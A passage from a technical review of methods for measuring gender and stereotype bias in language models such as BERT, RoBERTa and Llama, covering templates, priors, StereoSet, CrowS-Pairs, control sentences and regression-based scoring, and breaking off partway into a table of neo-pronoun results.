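Shrestha and colleagues explain the result differently. In the dimensions where the bias disappeared, sentences with negative words had a pseudo-perplexity 43% to 91% lower than sentences with positive words, meaning the model assigned them a higher probability. In resourcefulness, where some bias remained, the positive sentences had the lower pseudo-perplexity, by 53%. The researchers add that negative content is common in the news articles RoBERTa was trained on.

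This matters because the regression gives more weight to expected sentences. But extra weight alone cannot make a lean disappear. Suppose the model linked men with "impatient" as strongly as it links women with "patient". After the reversal, both words would score about −1.00, and so would any weighted average of them. The explanation therefore works only if the negative words lean toward women or hardly lean at all.

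We can redo the serenity calculation with unequal weights, treating the regression as a simple weighted average. If the negative sentences have 43% lower pseudo-perplexity, they get 1.75 times the weight, and the implied gap is −0.44 instead of −0.84. If they have 91% lower pseudo-perplexity, they get 11 times the weight, and the implied gap is about zero. For resourcefulness, the correction instead lowers the implied gap, from 0.05 to about −0.35.

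Reporting the negative words separately would help decide between the explanations. A serenity gap near −0.84 on those words would point to an offset or to a link with the topic. A gap near zero would mean the model links women with serenity but neither sex with its opposite, which is closer to what most people would call a stereotype. Shrestha and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could run this check.

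### Where the offset could come from

The prior comes from a sentence like "MASK is MASK". In a coherent probability model, it would be an average over every word that could fill the second gap:

$$P(\text{he})=\sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{he}\mid w)$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, not just the traits. After "was", likely words include "born", "killed" and "elected", which rarely follow "can be described as". Rewording the sentence therefore changes which other words the traits are compared with, and this can put the whole trait list above or below the average.

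For the past tense to move the gaps toward men, the odds of "he" with the trait shown must rise by more than the odds with it masked (the prior), or fall by less. Past-tense text may well mention men more often, but this doesn't fully explain the shift, because it should raise both odds, and dividing by the prior would then remove the effect. Nobody has published the two odds separately for these templates. Shrestha and colleagues avoided the question by rewriting common past-tense sentences in the present tense, on the grounds that people's traits can change. Their templates may therefore be less common than the sentences they started from.

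The prior sentence, "MASK is MASK", is also unlike most of BERT's training text. It hides two of its three words, whereas BERT was trained on passages with about 15% of the tokens selected for prediction. Some training passages did have masks side by side, since random masking sometimes hides neighbouring words, as Wagner and colleagues point out.

The pattern of masks can matter even when the model has the same information. Young and colleagues tested this on UL2-20B, a much larger masked model that also generates text. They hid extra parts of exam questions but still gave the hidden words to the part of the model that writes the answer. On average, two masking patterns led to different answers 14% of the time. UL2-20B works differently from BERT, so this figure doesn't carry over to BERT, but it is a reason to doubt that an extra mask only removes information.

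Tang and Jiang (2022) give more direct evidence about the prior in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*. They tested saved copies of BERT and RoBERTa from different points in training, using "MASK is a PROFESSION" with 923 professions. For each profession, they divided the probability of "he" by that of "she", with and without correcting for the prior, and measured how much the result fluctuated late in training. The corrected scores fluctuated by clearly different amounts in BERT models trained from different random starting points. Without the correction, most of this difference disappeared. They attribute this to the unstable prior, which they estimated from a single template, and warn against relying on it too heavily.

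This is an offset, since one unstable number affects all 923 professions. But Tang and Jiang varied the model and kept the wording fixed, so their result is only indirect evidence that rewording also produces an offset.

### How expected the sentence is

Rewording a sentence can also change how predictable it is to the model, which is measured by pseudo-perplexity (lower means more predictable). Shrestha and colleagues took the 9,066 probe sentences about conscientiousness for RoBERTa-large and sorted the 83% with a pseudo-perplexity below 100 into bins five points wide. The gap was statistically significant in all four bins below 20 and rarely significant above that. It averaged −0.95 in those four bins, against −0.77 for the full set. They conclude that the bias appears mainly in the most common ways of describing a trait.

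A stilted template may hide a bias that a natural one reveals. This could explain why a gap shrinks, but not why it changes direction, as many of RoBERTa's gaps did when "is" was changed to "was".

The bins are also hard to compare. The lower ones contain more sentences, so smaller gaps can reach significance there. With a quarter as many sentences, a gap has to be about twice as large. Pseudo-perplexity also depends on the group word, so rare words such as "sistren" probably end up in the higher bins, and the bins differ in vocabulary as well as phrasing. The analysis covers one dimension in one model.

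### Word senses and hidden pronouns

Some rewordings change what a trait word means. "She was cold" may be about the weather, but "she has a cold personality" cannot be. Among the words that Shrestha and colleagues used, "warm", "stable", "active", "weak" and "dirty" have similar double meanings. They relied on manual review of the templates to address this, and suggest checking the model's vectors to see which meaning they encode. Nobody has measured how much of the score change between templates comes from changes of meaning. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because it affects particular words, while the published results show scores shifting for whole lists.

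Masking the pronoun affects every trait in a template. With "her" masked too, "The lady is known for her empathy" becomes "The MASK is known for MASK empathy". The second mask could now stand for "its", so the sentence might be about a charity or a town. The baseline version has three masks. The extra mask weakens the sentence's connection with a person, which may be one reason the templates with the word "personality" showed almost no gap in BERT-large.

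One of those templates, "my father possesses a cautious personality", has no pronoun to hide. If its results matched those of the other three, hidden pronouns could not be the cause, but Shrestha and colleagues report results only for the four together.

### When the gendered word has little effect

A bias test relies on the gendered word affecting the model's result. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch on 508 books and gave it sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They then checked whether the model's vector for the job title lay on the male or female side of a line learned from pairs such as "king" and "queen". Explicitly mentioning a woman often made little difference to the result.

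The vector matched the gender of the subject in 82.5% of sentences where the job fitted the stereotype, and in 43.7% where it did not. Their figures for job titles without a female ending, rearranged here, show how little the subject mattered:

| Job title | On the male side, male subject | On the male side, female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupation | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly female occupation | 40% | 40% |

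Changing the ending of the job title had a large effect, while changing "man" to "woman" had almost none. For mostly male occupations with a female subject, a female ending raised the share on the female side from 9% to 83%.

If English models treat trait words similarly, minor features of a sentence could influence the result more than the group word does. This is far from certain, because Klein and colleagues studied professions, used a small training text of about 26 million words, and examined vectors instead of gap-filling probabilities. They also did not examine the position of "woman", where the model may record the subject's gender.

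Their score may even have its own offset. The classifier's dividing line includes a constant, but their formula for scoring job titles omits it, so zero may not be the true boundary. That would shift every job title in the same direction, but it wouldn't explain why the two columns are so similar.

### Training the same model again

The published BERT is one of many models that the same training process could have produced, because training starts from random parameters and presents the text in a random order. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the smaller BERT that differ only in these two respects. They tested each copy on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations in which a model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation between the model's lean toward one gender for each occupation and that occupation's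 gender balance in the United States.

The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%. Two researchers using equally accurate copies could therefore reach very different conclusions about bias. Some of the variation comes from the classifier that Sellam and colleagues trained on top of each copy, but they attribute a large part of it to BERT's own training.

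Tests that score sentences directly also give different results for different copies of the same model. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?* (2021), Aribandi, Tay and Metzler trained five copies each of the smaller and larger BERT. On CrowS-Pairs, the smaller copies scored the stereotyped sentence higher in an average of 57.1% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. For religion alone, the average was 68.9% and the standard deviation 8.0 points. On many pairs, three copies scored one sentence higher and two scored the other higher. Yet the copies performed about equally well on ordinary language tasks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that five copies of BERT tested on StereoSet also differed more on individual demographic groups than overall.

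Tang and Jiang found that, with the kind of score used in trait tests, the results for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between BERT training runs, so one run's scores account for roughly 36% of the variation in another's. A uniform shift in the scores cannot explain this, because it would leave the correlation unchanged. The differences between professions must change from run to run too, and the same may be true of traits.

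Scores also kept changing within a single training run. During the second half of RoBERTa's training, when its overall performance had levelled off, the standard deviation of each profession's ratio of "he" to "she" was between 21% and 95% of its mean. The ratios for common professions were no steadier than those for rare ones.

These results suggest a more basic reason why the score is sensitive to wording. Training adjusts the model's parameters to predict hidden words well on average. Many different parameter settings do this about equally well but differ in the probabilities they give "he" and "she" in a particular short sentence. Training does not require the model to treat "she is gentle" and "she can be described as gentle" alike.

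Shrestha and colleagues found that BERT-large leaned toward men and RoBERTa-large toward women, but they tested only one trained copy of each. Another copy might have shown a smaller gap or even the opposite one, so we can't yet attribute the difference to the training text or the models' design.

### Capital letters

The BERT versions that Shrestha and colleagues used ignore capital letters, but RoBERTa distinguishes "She" from "she". For consistency, they gave all the models lower-case text, so RoBERTa received sentences such as "she is cautious", which would normally begin with a capital. Tang and Jiang instead used "He" and "She" for RoBERTa.

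Writing the templates in lower case has an unknown effect on the gap. It probably makes both pronouns less likely at the start of a sentence, but this would not affect the gap if both fell by the same factor and the prior changed in the same way. Most of the 94 pairs of group words are nouns that follow "my" or "the", so they would be in lower case anyway, but the first word of the sentence would still lack its capital. A tester could measure the effect by running each template with and without capitals and comparing the gaps.

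## Using control sentences to check what the score reflects

A control sentence is a copy of a test sentence with the group or the trait changed. If a model scores "women are weak" higher than "women are strong", the tester can check whether it also scores "men are weak" higher than "men are strong". If it does, the higher score for "weak" may have little to do with women.

Researchers have studied such controls mainly on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) wrote the sentences in both collections, and these sentences vary more than the templates of a trait-rating test.

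### How the two collections work

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked American crowdworkers to write a stereotyped word, an "anti-stereotyped" word and an unrelated word for a group term, such as "girl" or "software developer". The worker then wrote a sentence with a gap that only the first two words would fit. One item reads "Girls tend to be more … than boys", with "soft" as the stereotype and "determined" as the anti-stereotype. Five other workers labelled the options, and the researchers kept the 83% of items on which at least three agreed. About half of the 16,995 items have this form, and the rest offer whole follow-up sentences as options.

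The *stereotype score* (*ss*) is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The unrelated option is a control for language ability. The *language modelling score* (*lms*) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two:

$$\text{icat}=\text{lms}\times\frac{\min(\text{ss},\,100-\text{ss})}{50}$$

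The smaller BERT had a stereotype score of 58.3% and a language modelling score of 85.4%, for a combined score of 71.2. The smaller RoBERTa had 50.5% and 68.2%, for a combined score of 67.5. RoBERTa's stereotype score is almost exactly 50%, but it rated the unrelated option as more likely in nearly a third of comparisons, so some of its apparent neutrality may come from choosing badly in general.

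CrowS-Pairs keeps the trait and changes the group. Nangia and colleagues asked workers to write a sentence about a historically disadvantaged group in the United States, then copy the sentence but replace that group with an advantaged one. For example, "Fat people can never really be attractive" became "Thin people can never really be attractive". In 218 of the 1,508 pairs, the first sentence contradicts a stereotype, so the sentence about the advantaged group counts as more stereotyped.

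Those 218 pairs are a rough control. A model that simply favoured sentences about disadvantaged groups would choose them equally often whether they stated a stereotype or contradicted one. The published scores, rearranged here, show that this did not happen:

| Model | Chose the disadvantaged group, stereotype stated | Chose the disadvantaged group, stereotype contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.1% | 43.1% |
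| RoBERTa | 66.3% | 48.6% |
| ALBERT | 67.7% | 36.7% |

The content of the sentence seems to matter in all three models, although the two sets contain different sentences and the second is small.

"CrowS-Pairs score" can refer to different measurements in different papers. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) scores the words that differ in each sentence pair instead of the shared ones, so a frequently used group name can raise the score by itself.

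### Why 50% counts as unbiased

In both collections, the ideal score is 50%. The reasoning is that a model without stereotypes has no grounds for preferring either sentence, so its preferences should split evenly. Strazda and Spanakis still applied this rule to Dutch in 2025, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as a robust evaluation framework.

The rule assumes that the two options would be equally likely without a stereotype. Nadeem and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, "The chef made … food", where the stereotyped word is "delicious" and the anti-stereotyped word is "disgusting". A model that has learned even basic facts about chefs should prefer "delicious".

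An artificial model that always picks the more negative option scored 56.4% on the single-sentence items, close to the smaller BERT's 58.7%. A preference for negative words can therefore produce a score of that size without any stereotyping.

Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, object to treating a model as unbiased when it chooses the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. A person who chose it that often would probably strike us as biased. Whether 50% makes sense depends on the alternative sentence. If a stereotype about women is paired with "all women are people", we might want the model to choose the stereotype 0% of the time. If it is paired with an insult to men, a model that chose each sentence half the time would be hostile to women in half the items and to men in the other half.

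### Defects in the sentence pairs

Many of the pairs are themselves faulty. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) catalogued such pitfalls in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. According to Pikuliak and colleagues, Blodgett's team found problems in as many as 94% of StereoSet's items and judged only 3% of CrowS-Pairs admissible. Nangia and colleagues had earlier asked crowdworkers to check 100 items from each collection, and the workers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs sample and 62% of the StereoSet sample. The gap between the estimates probably reflects how strict the judges were, but even by the mildest estimate, one pair in five is invalid.

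Some items, such as a StereoSet sentence about Norway's cold climate, contain no stereotype. Others concern the wrong group. Pikuliak and colleagues removed 103 of 250 gender items because they were not really about gender. Many of these used words like "grandfather" or "schoolgirl" and relied on beliefs about age.

Other pairs differ in more than the group they name. Nangia and colleagues found 23 pairs like "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters", where one sentence has an extra "not". One of their published examples pairs "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" with "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". The extra "the" before "Canada" could make the second sentence less likely, regardless of what the model has learned about Canadians. Another example pairs mentally ill people with white people, so it compares a disability with a race.

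Some pairs are well formed but hard to interpret. In one pair, a horse rears when its rider sees members of the Ku Klux Klan. The rider is named DeShawn in one sentence and Hunter in the other. If a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence with DeShawn, that may reflect the Klan's history of violence against Black people rather than a stereotype.

A trait-rating test avoids many of these faults because the tester writes a few templates and can check them all. But Pikuliak and colleagues argue that even perfect sentences would not make the StereoSet score valid.

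### Swapping the group in StereoSet

They took the gender, race and profession items from the quarter of StereoSet that was then public and made a control copy of each with a different group. For gender they swapped the words by hand. For race (in practice, countries and nationalities) and profession, a program substituted ten other groups at random. They also had colleagues write 142 Slovak items about a single stereotype, that men are more competent than women. For every item they calculated:

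$$\text{ss}=\log P(\text{stereotyped word})-\log P(\text{anti-stereotyped word})$$

If a positive score reflected a stereotype about the original group, the control group should score around zero or below. The table gives the results for the smaller RoBERTa and, in the last row, for a Slovak model. The final column shows how many of the items that count as stereotyped scored higher for the control group than for the original group.

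| Items | Mean, original group | Mean, control group | Correlation | Higher for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 39% |
| Gender, faulty items removed | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 35% |
| Race | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Profession | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Slovak gender | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 47% |

A correlation of 0.95 means the original and control scores share about 90% of their variation. RoBERTa chose between the two words mostly for reasons unrelated to the group. It picked the stereotyped word in 71% of the original gender items and 64% of the controls, so a tester who saw only the controls would report nearly as much bias. In six other English models, including BERT, DistilBERT and two sizes of ALBERT, the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.99.

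If swapping the group had no systematic effect, the final column would show just under half of the items scoring higher for the control group. The figure for professions is well below that, at 30%, so RoBERTa seems to have learned some stereotypes about them. The Slovak figure of 47% is about what chance would produce.

StereoSet also makes the opposite error, counting some items as free of the stereotype even though the original group moved the model toward it compared with the control group. In 50% to 64% of the items where the model preferred the anti-stereotyped word, it preferred that word even more strongly for the control group.

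The shared preference arises partly because stereotyped words tend to be more common. Pikuliak and colleagues compared the scores with how often the words appear in Google Books and found correlations of 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Frequency therefore accounts for at most about 17% of the variation. The rest may come from how well each word fits its sentence, which a frequency list doesn't measure.

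The percentages are also uncertain. Pikuliak and colleagues found that the smaller RoBERTa preferred the stereotyped word in 61% to 71% of items, depending on the type of bias, while Nadeem and colleagues had reported 53.6% for the same model on single-sentence items. The two teams used different portions of StereoSet, but RoBERTa's overall score was nearly the same on both (49.9% and 50.5%), so the reason for the gap is unclear.

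### Reversing the trait in CrowS-Pairs

CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, so the missing control is a different trait. Pikuliak and colleagues made two kinds of control from its gender pairs. In 66 pairs they negated the sentence, turning "women are weak" into "women aren't weak". In 65 they changed a word that carries the meaning, turning "women can't drive" into "women can't cook". A positive score means that the model prefers the sentence about the disadvantaged group. If the stereotype caused the preference, it should disappear or reverse in the control. These are RoBERTa's mean scores with 95% intervals:

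| Change | Original pairs | Control pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.32 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Different word | 0.26 ± 0.38 | 0.03 ± 0.40 | 0.76 |

Negating the sentence hardly changed the score, and in BERT it even rose, from 0.49 to 0.63. The model may score one group higher in sentences of that form, whatever the trait. But Pikuliak and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models of this size handle negation badly, so RoBERTa may process "weak" and "aren't weak" in much the same way. The negation test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

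Changing a word is a fairer control, and doing so brought the mean almost to zero, but with so few pairs the intervals are too wide to show that it fell. In a larger comparison, the researchers applied the CrowS-Pairs formula to the 250 StereoSet gender items. The mean was 0.17 for the stereotyped words and −0.05 for their opposites, and the intervals did not overlap. So the trait does affect the score, but many other factors do too.

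### A score from four sentences

Pikuliak and colleagues combine both controls in one score. It needs four sentences, with two groups and two opposed traits. Suppose a model gives the masked adjective these log probabilities, which are invented:

| | weak | strong | weak minus strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are … | −6.0 | −6.5 | 0.5 |
| Men are … | −5.2 | −6.0 | 0.8 |
| Women minus men | −0.8 | −0.5 | **−0.3** |

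StereoSet would use only the top row and count the model as stereotyping women, because "weak" beats "strong" by 0.5. But "weak" beats "strong" by 0.8 for men. The new score, *f*, is the difference between these two differences. With $\ell$ for the log probability:

$$f=\bigl[\ell(\text{women, weak})-\ell(\text{women, strong})\bigr]-\bigl[\ell(\text{men, weak})-\ell(\text{men, strong})\bigr]$$

Here the difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the odds of "weak" against "strong" are about 26% lower for women than for men, the reverse of the stereotype.

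To see what cancels, we can split each log probability into a constant, a part due to the group, a part due to the word, and a part due to their combination:

$$\ell(g,w)=a+b_g+c_w+d_{g,w}$$

Each bracket subtracts two sentences about the same group, which removes $a$ and $b_g$. Both brackets then contain $c_{\text{weak}}-c_{\text{strong}}$, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Only the combinations remain:

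$$f=d_{\text{women, weak}}-d_{\text{women, strong}}-d_{\text{men, weak}}+d_{\text{men, strong}}$$

If "weak" were a more common word and both its entries rose by 1, the brackets would become 1.5 and 1.8, and *f* would still be −0.3. If both entries for men fell by 0.4, their difference would still be 0.8.

For a trait-rating test, *f* is the gap for "strong" minus the gap for "weak". When the tester masks the group word instead, both gaps contain the same prior, so the subtraction removes the prior and any offset that the two traits share.

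These results are for the same sets of items. A positive *f* means that the model links the stereotyped word more strongly with the original group than with the control group.

| Items | Mean *f* | Change in odds | Items with positive *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 20% | 60% |
| Gender, faulty items removed | 0.22 ± 0.08 | 25% | 64% |
| Race | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 10% | 54% |
| Profession | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 28% | 62% |
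| Slovak gender | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 4% | 54% |

The English results are all above zero. The intervals for race and profession are probably too narrow, because they treat ten controls for one sentence as ten separate items, but both would still exclude zero if they were three times as wide. The bias is much smaller than it appears under StereoSet's formula. For gender, it is 0.18, about a fifth of the original mean of 0.84.

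We can also split *f* into the gaps for the two words. In the English gender items, the stereotyped word was more likely for the original group by 0.09 and its opposite was less likely by 0.10, as a stereotype should produce. The two gaps were almost uncorrelated across items (0.14), which gives little sign of a shared offset. In the Slovak items, both words were more likely for the original group, by 0.08 and 0.05, and the gaps correlated at 0.79. A tester who used only the stereotyped word would have reported a stereotype, even though the opposite word showed a gap more than half as large in the same direction.

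The new score rarely picks out the same items as the old ones. It agreed with StereoSet's formula about the direction of bias in 51% to 62% of items, and with the CrowS-Pairs formula in 53% to 64%, where coin tosses would agree in about half. The correlations were at most 0.32. Pikuliak and colleagues see this as a sign that the older scores are unpredictable, but for StereoSet most of it follows from the earlier result. If original and control scores have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between *f* and the original score has to be:

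$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

For $\rho$ = 0.95 this is 0.16, and the observed figure for gender was 0.20. Weak agreement shows that the two scores measure different things, but it doesn't show which one is right.

Wording can still affect the score even with four sentences. Pikuliak and colleagues noticed that results for Slovak sentences of the form "women don't know how to …" often flipped when they changed the sentences to the past tense. They report this informally and give no count. Because *f* removes any offset that both words share, the flips suggest that rewording can change the association itself.

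Matched sets are also hard to write. All four sentences have to sound natural, and the stereotype must not also apply to the control group. When a program replaces Ethiopia with a random country, it may pick Sudan, which people may stereotype in a similar way. The difference between the groups then shrinks, and the model looks less biased than it is.

### Opposites and paraphrases in generative models

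Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, applied the same idea to nine versions of generative models, such as Llama and GPT-OSS. They started with 158 to 194 stereotypes in each of four languages (English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese). Two other language models wrote up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype and an opposite for each paraphrase. For "women talk a lot", one paraphrase was "women chatter constantly", with the opposite "are quiet and reserved". They told these two models not to form opposites by adding "not", because language models handle negation poorly. Native speakers accepted over 90% of the sample they checked.

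In one example, the smaller Llama 3.1 gave these average log probabilities per token:

| | good at math | bad at math |
|---|---|---|
| Boys are … | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls are … | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 |

The first column suggests that the model links mathematical ability with girls, but the second suggests that it links inability with girls too, which a tester who used only the first column would miss. The columns differ by 0.15, slightly in the direction of the usual stereotype about boys.

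For 17% to 30% of the stereotypes, depending on the model and language, the model preferred the same group for an attribute and its opposite. If the two preferences were unrelated, we would expect this contradiction in about half of the stereotypes. Single comparisons are therefore better than chance, but wrong too often to support a claim about any one stereotype.

Signed scores are awkward to average, since a lean toward boys on one stereotype cancels a lean toward girls on another. Stepanova and colleagues therefore also calculate the *mutual information* between group and attribute, which averages the pointwise version over all the combinations. Let $x_g$ be the average log probability of the attribute after group *g*, and $y_g$ that of its opposite. They treat the two as the only possible endings:

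$$q_g=\frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g}+e^{y_g}}$$

With *K* groups and *p* as the average of the $q_g$, the measure is:

$$I=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}\left[q_g\log_2\frac{q_g}{p}+(1-q_g)\log_2\frac{1-q_g}{1-p}\right]$$

*I* is 0 when knowing the group doesn't help predict the ending, and it is at most 1 bit. In the example, *q* is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, so *I* is only about 0.001 bits. If *q* were 0.45 for one group and 0.55 for the other, *I* would still be only 0.007 bits.

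For small differences between two groups, *I* is proportional to the square of the four-sentence score. This makes *I* easy to average, but *I* no longer shows whether the model follows the stereotype or reverses it. Also, because a square is never negative, random errors add up instead of cancelling, so a model with no real associations would still score above zero.

The scores remained sensitive to wording even with opposites added. Stepanova and colleagues randomly split each stereotype's paraphrases into two halves of about five each and ranked the stereotypes by strength with each half. For mutual information, the two rankings correlated at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.56 in Chinese to 0.68 in English. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, rankings from two single paraphrases would correlate at only about 0.25. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that tests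 using one template are unreliable.

They also checked whether paraphrases that looked less like the original changed the score more, and found almost no relationship. They take this as evidence that the measure is robust to surface changes. Given the moderate correlations between halves, the result could equally mean that a slight rewording moves the score about as much as a thorough one.

### What a few words leave unmeasured

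All these scores compare two words out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In this invented example, the four-sentence score for "weak" and "strong" is exactly zero:

| Word | After "women are" | After "men are" |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| strong | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| fragile or delicate | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Yet words that portray the group as weak have a total probability of 0.020 for women, five times the 0.004 for men. Pikuliak and colleagues argue that a proper test would sort all possible words into stereotyped, neutral and anti-stereotyped categories and compare their total probabilities. Nobody has such a list for every sentence, so they suggest examining the model's most probable answers afterwards, much as Choenni and colleagues do when they let the model supply the traits. Mutual information has the same limitation, because it treats the two chosen endings as the only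 ones, even if the model would almost never produce either.

The subtraction can also hide a bias that many testers would want to find. Suppose "beautiful" and "ugly" both become three times as probable when the sentence is about a woman. The four-sentence score is zero because both words rose by the same factor, even though the model is more likely to mention looks when the sentence is about a woman. Testers can keep this bias visible by reporting the gap for each word alongside the difference between the two gaps.

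## Deciding from the scores whether a model is biased

A typical trait test produces thousands of association scores, from which the tester has to decide whether the model is biased. Some researchers call a model biased if the average gap isn't zero. Others also check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Shrestha and colleagues object that both rules treat all templates and trait words as interchangeable, and that neither compares the gap with the scatter of the scores. They propose a regression to address both problems.

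### The regression

For each trait dimension, such as empathy, they fit a mixed model, which estimates one effect of interest while allowing for variation among sampled items:

$$\text{score}\sim\text{gender}+(1\mid\text{template})+(1\mid\text{trait word})$$

Written out for one sentence *i*, with template *k* and trait *t*, this means:

$$a_i=\beta_0+\beta_1 m_i+u_k+v_t+e_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a male group word and 0 for a female one, so $\beta_1$ is the gap. The term $u_k$ raises or lowers every score from template *k* by the same amount, and $v_t$ does the same for every score from trait word *t*. The regression treats these shifts as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, because other testers would have picked other templates and traits. The error $e_i$ is whatever remains.

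Each sentence's weight is 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity, so for BERT-large, "She is a considerate person" counts 7.7 times as much as "She is a concerned person".

A model counts as biased on a dimension only if the gap is significant at the 5% level and gender accounts for at least 1% of the variation in scores (*R*² of 0.01). Shrestha and colleagues call the bias small from 0.01, medium from 0.09 and large from 0.25.

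| Part of the method | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Random term for the template | Some templates give higher scores to both sexes |
| Random term for the trait word | Some traits give higher scores to both sexes |
| Weights | Odd sentences would count as much as common ones |
| Significance test | A gap can arise by chance |
| *R*² threshold | With thousands of sentences, even a trivial gap can be significant |

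The *R*² threshold of 0.01 is much harder to pass than the significance test. RoBERTa-large had 9,066 sentences about conscientiousness. In a simple comparison of that many independent scores, a gap becomes significant once *R*² passes about 0.0004, and the threshold is about 24 times that.

An *R*² of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 0.20 standard deviations, by the formula given earlier for two equal groups. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen male score is then higher than a randomly chosen female score 56% of the time. With an *R*² of 0.09, the gap is 0.63 standard deviations and the male score is higher 67% of the time.

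The weights are based on the assumption that scores from unexpected sentences are noisier. If they aren't, the weights only change how much each sentence contributes to the gap.

### Two earlier studies, recalculated

Shrestha and colleagues first tried the method on two published tests of the smaller BERT. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) used American labour statistics to choose 20 jobs held mostly by women, 20 held mostly by men and 20 with a roughly even split. It combined these jobs with 18 everyday terms for people, such as "my mother", in five templates, such as "… applied for the position of …". *Don’t Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) tested 104 nouns, most of them job titles.

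| Words tested | Published gap | Gap from the mixed model | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs held mostly by women | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| Jobs held mostly by men | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Jobs with an even split | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 104 nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The direction matches every time and the size matches closely in three rows, but the gap for women's jobs shrank by 30%. The weights are a more likely cause than the random terms, because each job and template appears with both male and female words, and a shift that affects both sexes equally cancels out of the gap.

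The *R*² column is new because, for English, Bartl and colleagues had tested only whether further training changed the scores, not whether the scores for men and women differed. The jobs with an even split of men and women are the most informative, since the labour market can't explain why BERT favours men there, and the bias still counts as medium.

A gap of 0.41 counts as medium for the jobs, whereas BERT-large's gap of 0.99 for empathy counts as small. The formula implies a standard deviation within each sex of about 0.5 for the jobs and about 2.6 for empathy, probably because scores vary less across everyday terms like "my mother" than across the list of 94 pairs. A tester can therefore make a model look less biased by this measure by adding rare group words.

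### Results for the seven models

The table shows the gaps for traits. Negative numbers mean a link with women, and an asterisk marks the results that count as bias.

| Model | Empathy | Order | Resourcefulness | Serenity | Extroversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.36* | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.27 |
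| BERT-large | 0.99* | 0.69* | 0.86* | 0.47* | 0.71* | 0.61* | 0.64* | 1.01* | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.20 | −0.43* | −0.39* | −0.21 | 0.54* | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.70* | −0.30* | −0.74* | −1.08* | −0.86* | −0.77* | −0.77* | −0.26 | −0.61* |
| ALBERT-base | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| ALBERT-large | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.38 | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.56 | 0.12 |
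| DistilBERT | −0.37* | −0.07 | −0.22* | −0.36* | −0.25* | −0.05 | −0.23* | −0.21* | −0.16 |

Of the 63 results, 26 count as bias, and 24 of those are small. The other two, RoBERTa-large's gaps for serenity and extroversion, are medium. Both ALBERT models count as unbiased on all nine dimensions.

BERT-base and BERT-large lean in opposite directions on every dimension. They were trained on the same text, so the text alone can't determine which way a model leans. Shrestha and colleagues note that the ranking from least to most biased nearly follows the number of parameters, but they don't claim that size causes bias. With seven models from four families, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

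ALBERT's apparent lack of bias depends on the choice of measure. ALBERT-large has a gap of −0.56 for emotional stability, which counts as no bias, while DistilBERT's gap of −0.21 on the same dimension counts as bias. ALBERT-large's average absolute gap across the nine dimensions is also larger, at 0.33 against 0.21. For emotional stability, the published *R*² ranges imply that the scores have a standard deviation of at least 4.4 in ALBERT-large and at most about 1.0 in DistilBERT. ALBERT's scores vary so much from sentence to sentence that gender accounts for very little of the variation, even though the average scores for men and women differ.

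### Neo-pronouns

Shrestha and colleagues also compared male and female words with five neo-pronouns, which are invented or rare pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". In this comparison, a positive gap means the traits favour the male words.

| Model | Male words minus neo-pronouns, range over nine dimensions |
|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 7.40 to 8.52 |
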